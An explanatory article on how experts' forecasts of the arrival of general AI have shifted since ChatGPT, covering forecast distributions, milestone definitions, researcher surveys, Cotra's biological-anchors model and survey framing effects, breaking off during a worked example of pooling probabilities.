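# Expert uncertainty about when general AI will arrive, since ChatGPT

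## What a forecast of general AI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that does the great majority of cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have long forecast when it will arrive, and since late 2022 most of them have moved their dates earlier. Some now expect it around 2027, while others still expect it in the second half of the century. Part of that gap is a real dispute about AI, and the rest arises because people give dates for different events or reduce a wide range of possible dates to one year.

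The systems behind the change are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a web of billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. Developers keep buying more of it because bigger training runs have fairly regularly produced more capable models. Researchers track the gains with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark can no longer show gains once models reach the top of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), notes that this often happens within two years of a leading benchmark's release.

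OpenAI released ChatGPT, a large language model with a simple chat window, in November 2022. It had 100 million users within two months, and governments and investors joined researchers in asking when AGI would arrive.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some threshold. A proper timeline gives a probability for each date. The table shows how likely two invented forecasters, at the end of 2026, think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of each year listed.

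| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 2% |
| 2031 | 40% | 5% |
| 2036 | 47% | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2046 | 54% | 75% |
| 2100 | 70% | 98% |
| After 2100, or never | 30% | 2% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%. It is 2040 for both forecasts, so a news story that gave only medians would make A and B look the same. But the chance that general AI arrives in the next five years is 40% under A and 5% under B, and a government that believed A would act very differently from one that believed B.

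The quartiles are the dates at which the total reaches 25% and 75%. B's are 2036 and 2046, so half of B's probability sits in a single decade. A's lower quartile is 2029, and A has no upper quartile this century at all, because A keeps 30% back for "after 2100, or never". (Someone who gives "never" more than half has no median either.)

The hazard rate is the chance that general AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In year t it is P(T = t) / P(T ≥ t), where T is the year of arrival. A's forecast implies a hazard rate of about 10% a year up to 2031, but only about 1.4% a year from 2037 to 2040. B's rises from 1% a year to nearly 10%. A may think that the current approach will either succeed soon or stall, while B may expect a long research effort that succeeds around 2040.

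Hazard rates also determine how a forecaster's view should change if AGI doesn't arrive. If 2031 ends without AGI, A's median moves from 2040 to 2100, because A had 60 points of probability left for later dates and 30 of those lie between 2032 and 2100. B's median moves back by less than a year. Neither forecaster has changed their mind, so when a published date moves, the reason may be only that time has passed without AGI.

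Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord complains that anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, and will call the forecast a failure when the fifth year passes.

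A forecast year can also mislead readers who overlook the chance that AGI never arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Including that chance gives a probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it is seven or eight years later than 2050, a bigger difference than many of the forecast changes that make news.

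### Five thresholds

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows what event it refers to. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, mostly avoids the term AGI as too loose and forecasts dates for narrower milestones. The first three milestones below come from that model. The last two come from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes. The milestones are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

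- An automated coder does all of an AI company's programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it as the point where the company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the model's own test, the AI gets 5% of the company's computing power and must keep the project moving as fast as human programmers would without AI.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has what the modelers call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. For this part of the work the AI gets 1% of the computing power.
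- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
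- Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

Only the first step of this ladder holds by definition, since a SAR must also qualify as an automated coder. HLMI requires more than TED-AI in that "every task" includes physical work and the machine must be cheaper than people, whereas TED-AI can leave 5% of remote jobs and all hands-on jobs to people. But TED-AI has to match top experts, while HLMI is compared only with "human workers".

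FAOL comes last because respondents give it the latest date, though there is little logical reason to do so. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every job. Yet among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, the median dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have pictured employers adopting the machines, even though both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

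The same label can have different meanings in different papers. An older survey defined HLMI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower standard than the AI Impacts definition. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions, and in one passage they apply the older one to AI Impacts results that were based on the stricter one. They also rank TED-AI above HLMI, which is right under the older definition but doubtful under the AI Impacts one.

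Some widely quoted dates depend on two other definitions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a list of four conditions. 80,000 Hours considers that list too strict because it includes general robotic skill, and too loose because it includes no test of work over long periods or new scientific insight.

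None of these thresholds is precise, and the vagueness matters more as AI gets closer to them. Ord mentions in the Forethought essay that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* already argued that the leading systems count as AGI. He uses a stricter standard but accepts that the matter is debatable.

### In the laboratory, on the market, in the economy

Two people can share a definition of general AI and still forecast different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people build it into widely used products and workflows. Later, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first event and economists the third, so forecasts of "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" may both turn out right.

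Experts disagree about how long the gaps last. American factories began using electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software can reach users over the internet in days, as ChatGPT did, and a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own rollout. But a firm can't reorganize its work around a new tool as quickly as it can download one, so ChatGPT's user count is much better evidence about the second stage than about the third.

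Surveys define the event at different points along this line. When Grace and colleagues asked about individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to, so a task can count as feasible before anyone has built the system. The question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel requires a product on sale and a majority of experts who accept that it qualifies. "Transformative AI", another common target, belongs wholly to the third stage, because Holden Karnofsky, who coined the term, meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

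Which stage matters depends on the decision. A dangerous capability can do harm before any wide release, so safety rules have to be timed to the first stage. Retraining programs can start later, once there are signs of the third.

### A prover of theorems that cannot run an office

An AI system might prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet lose track of invoices, double-book the meeting room and forget what it promised a supplier when put in charge of a small office for a month. It is unclear whether such a system would count as AGI.

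In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The combined forecast put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, furthest away, at 27 years, a decade later than wiring a new house. AI need not gain abilities in the order that people find them hard, though, and Sarma and colleagues allow that it may stay "jagged", exceptional in some domains and weak in others.

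The system fails HLMI, FAOL and the Forecasting Research Institute's test, because a single task or occupation that machines cannot do is enough to fail each of them. It would also fail TED-AI. That test allows the AI to miss 5% of remote jobs, which would cover office management alone, but a system that loses track of its work over several weeks would do badly at most other remote jobs too. It is unclear whether the system would pass the automated coder and SAR tests. Neither involves an office, and a system that is brilliant at proofs might also be brilliant at programming, unless it also loses track of long software projects.

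A system could meet all four of Metaculus's conditions, including the one for robotic skill, and still be unable to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours objects to this looseness in the definition. The Metaculus forecasters could therefore be right about their question while employers saw nothing they would call AGI.

A graded measure avoids having to judge a system as either AGI or not. Sarma and colleagues describe one, by Dan Hendrycks and others, that scores AI on ten areas of human cognition. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. The theorem prover would score high on reasoning and low on memory. Those scores would describe it better than any of the thresholds, but they give a forecaster no single event to date. The prover is not AGI in the ordinary sense of doing the great majority of cognitive work.

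### Doubt within one forecaster, disagreement between many

Averaging the probabilities given by a panel's members can produce a very uncertain forecast for different reasons. All ten people on a panel might think AGI could come at any time from 2028 to 2070, because they lack evidence. Or five might be sure of 2030 and five sure of 2060, in which case at least five are badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out which assumption divides them.

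The variance of a pooled forecast, a measure of its spread, equals the average variance of the individual forecasts, which reflects each expert's own uncertainty, plus the variance of the forecasts' means, which reflects disagreement between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) made a split of this kind for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. They found that 49% of the variation was the experts' own uncertainty and 51% was disagreement between them. Those figures cover all the questions on which panelists could give a range, such as how many working hours will involve AI in 2030, so they are only indirect evidence about AGI dates.

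Pooling survey forecasts into a single curve hides how much respondents disagree. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) therefore recommends reporting both how likely the typical respondent thinks an event is and how far respondents differ. In its reanalysis of the 2023 AI Impacts data, which merges the questions about tasks and occupations, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048. A quarter of respondents gave less than 1%, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

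Each respondent's curve in such surveys depends partly on how the analysts fit it. Respondents give three pairs of year and probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them. This smooth curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The choice of curve barely changes the result across the whole sample, but it is a reason not to rely on any one person's curve.

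Agreeing on a definition would reduce the disagreement, but a good deal would remain. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether present methods will reach AGI without a further conceptual advance (the sufficiency question). These methods use large neural networks, which developers improve with more computing power, more data, reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), longer thinking time and tools.

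## Forecasts before ChatGPT

A decade before ChatGPT, specialists did not agree on how to build general AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 on which lines of research would contribute most. Respondents could choose several, and cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%) and faster hardware (37%). A third chose methods that were not yet known. Most respondents still gave dates for general AI's arrival, and for the next ten years the typical date in such surveys stayed between 2040 and the early 2060s.

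### Mid-century, survey after survey

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, sent their questions to 549 people and got 170 replies (31%). They surveyed participants in one conference on the philosophy of AI and two on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI researchers. Each respondent named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. The survey used the older definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet.

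In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of general AI was 2040 among the AGI conference-goers, 2048 among the philosophers' group, and 2050 in the other two groups. The overall median was 2040, which is why people usually quote the result as "2040 to 2050". The AGI group gave 72 of the 170 replies, so the overall median depends heavily on people who chose to attend a meeting about building AGI. The median for a 90% chance, 2075, is also too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who answered "never" to that question.

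The results of such a poll depend heavily on who answers. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those voting said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines never would. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's form, calling it "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who had refused, to find out whether they thought like Dreyfus, but only three answered, which is too few to tell.

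The computer scientist Toby Walsh suspected that specialists outside the AGI community would be more cautious. His *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the earlier survey's 170 respondents were leading AI experts. Walsh put the question to a larger sample. The median forecasts were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, even though he kept the easier definition.

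AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The combined forecast gave HLMI, now under the strict definition, a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

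Even then, some answers suggested that respondents had no settled view. Those asked about full automation of labor gave it a 50% chance only by 2138, 77 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The North Americans expected one job, AI researcher, to be automated in 124 years, 50 years later than they expected HLMI.

| When asked | Respondents | Threshold | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
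| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | HLMI (every task, better and more cheaply) | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Every or almost every task people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning authors | HLMI (every task, better and more cheaply) | 2060 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). A small group of its respondents had also answered in 2016, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in so small a group that shift could easily be chance. AI Impacts ran its second survey in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By then OpenAI had released its predecessors, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the HLMI date had moved by one year. Sarma and colleagues give the survey's median date for full automation of labor as 2164, which is 26 years later than in 2016 despite the new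 models.

If respondents' views had not changed, six years without HLMI should have pushed their forecasts a few years later, so the 2022 respondents were perhaps slightly more optimistic about HLMI than the 2016 respondents. However, the two groups were mostly different people.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

One reason to ignore all these dates is the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested it on a collection of 257 published predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the author gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones, and the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much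 the same. The usual explanation is that a date about 20 years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't prove them wrong in their current career. (A rival theory holds that people predict AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.)

These data are weak evidence. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction appealed to expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions. The share that lay 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists,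 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Predictions in that range were therefore clearly common among AGI researchers and futurists, but nearly as many of the other AI researchers' predictions (23%) lay more than 75 years ahead. The data also have a selection problem, since someone who thinks AI is 200 years away has little reason to publish a date.

The surveys also don't fit the joke that general AI is always the same number of years away. The median forecast was about 27 years ahead in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 45 years ahead in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and 38 years ahead in the 2022 one. If researchers had given the same number of years in both AI Impacts surveys, the median date would have moved six years later, but it moved about a year earlier.

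Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight has lasted better than their statistics. Grind is progress that comes from a known kind of work and enough money, and people predict it fairly well. Their best example is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody can predict when an insight will come, and their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that no one in 2012 could have said when to expect a proof of. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept the argument "computers will be fast enough by year X, so AI will arrive by year X" only from someone who has shown that the rest of the work is grind.

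### Biological anchors: a date from the size of the brain

The most influential forecast before ChatGPT was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on AI risk. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that world output doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking bioanchors*, the method treats compute as the key bottleneck. Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then when someone could afford it.

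Cotra measured training compute in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. Cotra made six estimates, each based on something in biology, of how many FLOPs it would take to train transformative AI.

- The lifetime anchor is the compute that a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 32 years, that comes to about 10²⁴. Cotra's median is much higher, about 10²⁸, partly because machines that people design tend to be less efficient than what evolution produces. This anchor gets only 5% of the weight.
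- Three neural network anchors start from a model that runs on about as much compute as a brain, and differ in how hard it is to train. Their medians run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor is the compute that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, and it is the highest.

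Cotra puts most weight on the neural network anchors, which use this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the compute the model uses for each second of its experience. Cotra sets it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, and K and α come from experiments on smaller networks.

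H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to learn whether the model did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word and might be a few minutes for a customer service call. If a model had to learn the kind of abilities that evolution tested over whole generations, as it might, H could be several years. The training compute required is proportional to H, so going from one second to three years increases it about 100 million times. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

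Cotra combined the six estimates into one probability distribution, reserving 10% of the probability for the possibility that all six were too low. The distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

The second half of the model turns compute into dates. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so if training required 10³¹ FLOP, it would have cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. She also assumed that compute per dollar would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the requirement about every three years until they hit a limit. By 2035, the price of compute would have fallen 64-fold and the requirement 32-fold, reducing the cost to about $49 billion, which a very large company or a government could pay. If the initial requirement were 10³⁸ FLOP, the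 cost would be ten million times higher, and nobody could pay it for decades.

The probability for each year is therefore the share of the compute distribution that someone can afford by then:

P(affordable by year t) = P(C ≤ S(t) × D(t) × A(t))

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive depends on how much computation training it would require with 2020 methods, the most that anyone will spend on one training run, the FLOP per dollar, and the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was about 2050.

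These are dates by which someone could pay for the training run, which a developer would still have to carry out. Cotra also excluded outside events that might stop research, such as strict regulation, much as Müller and Bostrom had told their respondents to do.

### Cotra's update of August 2022

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. Her odds for 2036 tripled, from 0.18 to 0.54, so she was treating what she had learned as three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

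Her most important reason was that she had lowered her estimate of what the first transformative system would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Now she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the remaining abilities. That needs a smaller model and probably shorter training horizons, since programming offers plenty of data and quick feedback, and the model wouldn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that language models would become transformative simply by growing to about the size of a brain.

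Cotra had other reasons for shortening her forecast. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She had also treated research progress as a fixed trend, without accounting for profitable AI products attracting more money and speeding it up. Recent progress in AI mattered less. Neural networks had kept improving with scale for two years, which "modestly" raised her confidence, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. But researchers had found that a network of a given size should train on more data than people had thought. Because Cotra had based the size of her network on the brain, this raised her estimate of the compute needed, which favored a later date.

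Most of the ten-year change in Cotra's forecast came from rethinking the route to general AI and correcting her model's inputs. The change is therefore weaker evidence of what AI could do in 2022 than its size suggests. This also explains why her forecast moved so far while the broad survey's did not change. She had a written model in which she could find and correct a wrong number, whereas survey respondents who give a date in a few minutes have nothing comparable to revise. Cotra warned that her numbers were volatile and that most of her friends and colleagues already believed in short timelines.

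The new forecast was lopsided, like Forecaster A's. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, it implied a 23% chance in the next four years, or about 6% a year. If it had not arrived by 2040, the chance over the following ten years was 20%, or about 2% a year. Cotra defended the drop by arguing that spending on training was growing too fast to last. If training runs costing tens of billions of dollars did not produce transformative AI, budgets would stop multiplying and progress would slow.

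### Does enough compute give general AI?

The main objection to biological anchors is that nothing in the model connects the compute of a brain to the arrival of AGI. Cotra assumed the connection when she gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020, with a large but not astronomical amount of compute, would produce a transformative model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, rejected the anchors. He argued that evolution and engineers reach their results in such different ways that little can be inferred about the resources one needs from the resources the other used. He also thought that new paradigms drive progress more than steady gains in efficiency do. Hardly anyone believes that researchers could match any result of 2021 by using the techniques from before deep learning with 50 times the compute, but he pointed out that they could if algorithms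 had merely become about 50 times more efficient since then.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a related weakness that a reader found in one of the inputs. Cotra estimated that the technology of 2020 was about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, by making comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are a poor measure of how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

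Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting rough bounds. It shows roughly when compute will pass from far below any plausible requirement for AGI to above most of them. Anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away then has to explain why even that much compute won't be enough. This is a fair reply to people who dismissed AGI this century as science fiction. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a missing insight could delay AGI after enough compute is available, and a new paradigm could bring it long before.

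*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's 2020 model was close on spending and the price of compute but far too low on algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize for it directly. This gave gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold the model implied. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

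When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. One badly chosen growth rate had caused more error than all the strange anchors. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned of a similar problem in his own critique. Cotra gave a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for other core inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, which made the final forecast look too certain. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favor.

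Alexander also argues that Yudkowsky's paradigm shift has not happened, since measured progress has stayed fairly smooth. He counts the models introduced in 2024 that think at length before answering as a kink in the trend, not a new paradigm. If they are a new paradigm, Yudkowsky was arguably right about how progress would come. Either way, the corrected date of 2030 still depends on Cotra's assumption that enough compute, used with roughly current methods, will produce general AI.

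## How the surveys moved in 2023 and 2024

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers barely changed their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In a survey in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, they moved it 13 years earlier. The researchers probably changed their minds, but the same survey shows that few of them had a firm date. Two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates 17 years apart, and two nearly equivalent thresholds gave dates 69 years apart.

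### The October 2023 survey

For the third AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The team offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on general AI had no special reason to take part.

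Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and the team received 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then averaged all the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

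| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2164 | 2116 |

The individual answers behind these averages vary widely. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw responses, the middle 70% of people who answered in years put a 50% chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. Among people who answered in probabilities, the middle 70% gave HLMI a 4% to 75% chance of being feasible within 20 years. The published charts show a thin confidence band around the average curve. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, not because respondents agreed more. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

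Respondents seem not to have realized how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

The response rate was 15%, and the people who replied may have been unusual, so the team looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Women, people in industry and highly cited authors were less common among those who replied, as were people in Asia, to a smaller degree. In *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics of the survey, Grace (2025) argues that a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date, because respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest did. Enthusiasts can't have driven the result, because only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would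 arrive.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The team randomly assigned people to answer in years or in probabilities to test for a framing effect, which is a change in the answer caused by the wording of the question. They found a large one. People who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, while people who answered in probabilities put the same point 34 years away, in 2057. Because the assignment was random, the gap can't come from different kinds of researcher getting different versions.

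The raw answers show the same thing without any curve fitting. The median person who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The median person who answered in probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance only within 40 years.

The effect also appears in the 2016 and 2022 surveys and in questions about single jobs. In Adamczewski's example, retail salesperson, half of the respondents who were asked for the probability of automation by 2043 gave 50% or less. Of those who were asked for the year when automation would become 50% likely, only about 15% named 2043 or later.

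Nobody knows which version gives the better forecast. One possible explanation for the gap between them is that people with no numbers of their own take them from the question. Someone with no settled view who is asked for the chances at 10, 20 and 40 years may write 10%, 30% and 50%, because the numbers ought to rise and certainty seems rash. The same person, when asked for years, may write 5, 20 and 50, because those are round numbers. Both sets of answers look reasonable, but the first puts the 50% date 40 years away and the second puts it 20 years away.

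The headline estimate of 2047 depends on AI Impacts' decision to ask half the sample for years and half for probabilities, and to weight the halves equally. Asking only for years would have given 2040. Asking only for probabilities would have given 2057, close to the 2022 survey's 2060. The 2022 survey used the same split, so the split doesn't explain the change between the two surveys. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

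### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to justify. The chance of FAOL by any date should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by then, but respondents gave FAOL lower chances. Among people who answered in probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The team put the two questions to different random groups, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves, and the difference must come from the questions.

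Grace and colleagues discuss the differences between the HLMI and FAOL questions in their preprint. Only in the HLMI question were people asked to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The FAOL answers could therefore include the risk of a war or a collapse in research, though that risk would have to be very high to add 69 years. Some people may also have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have estimated when all jobs would be automated instead of when they could be. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues also make it when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

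The order of the questions may matter most. Before people gave a date for FAOL, they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and dated that too. The most popular choices were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work, ahead of science and healthcare. People who have just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs together. If this explanation is right, the FAOL group had considered obstacles that the HLMI group had skipped over, which would be a reason to take 2116 more seriously than most people do.

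A third estimate from the same survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. The estimate may be too long, since 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. But it is weak evidence about general AI, because the areas respondents work in don't cover everything people can do.

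A researcher with a worked-out view of general AI would give similar dates however the question was asked. Most respondents evidently had no such view and put together an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Their answers about narrower tasks suggest the same. The later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, even though the date for doing every task had moved earlier. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that need more careful analysis, and not acting on the exact numbers.

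People who quote the survey mostly leave this problem out. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite it and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. As a result, the HLMI date of 2047 became known as the researchers' forecast, while the FAOL date of 2116 is almost unknown.

### How to pool forecasts that disagree

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by some year at 5%, 20% and 80%. The mean is 35% and the median is 20%. A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds.

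1. Turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.053, 0.25 and 4.
2. Multiply the odds together and take the cube root, since there are three people. The product is about 0.053, and its cube root is 0.375.
3. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.375 / 1.375 = 27%.

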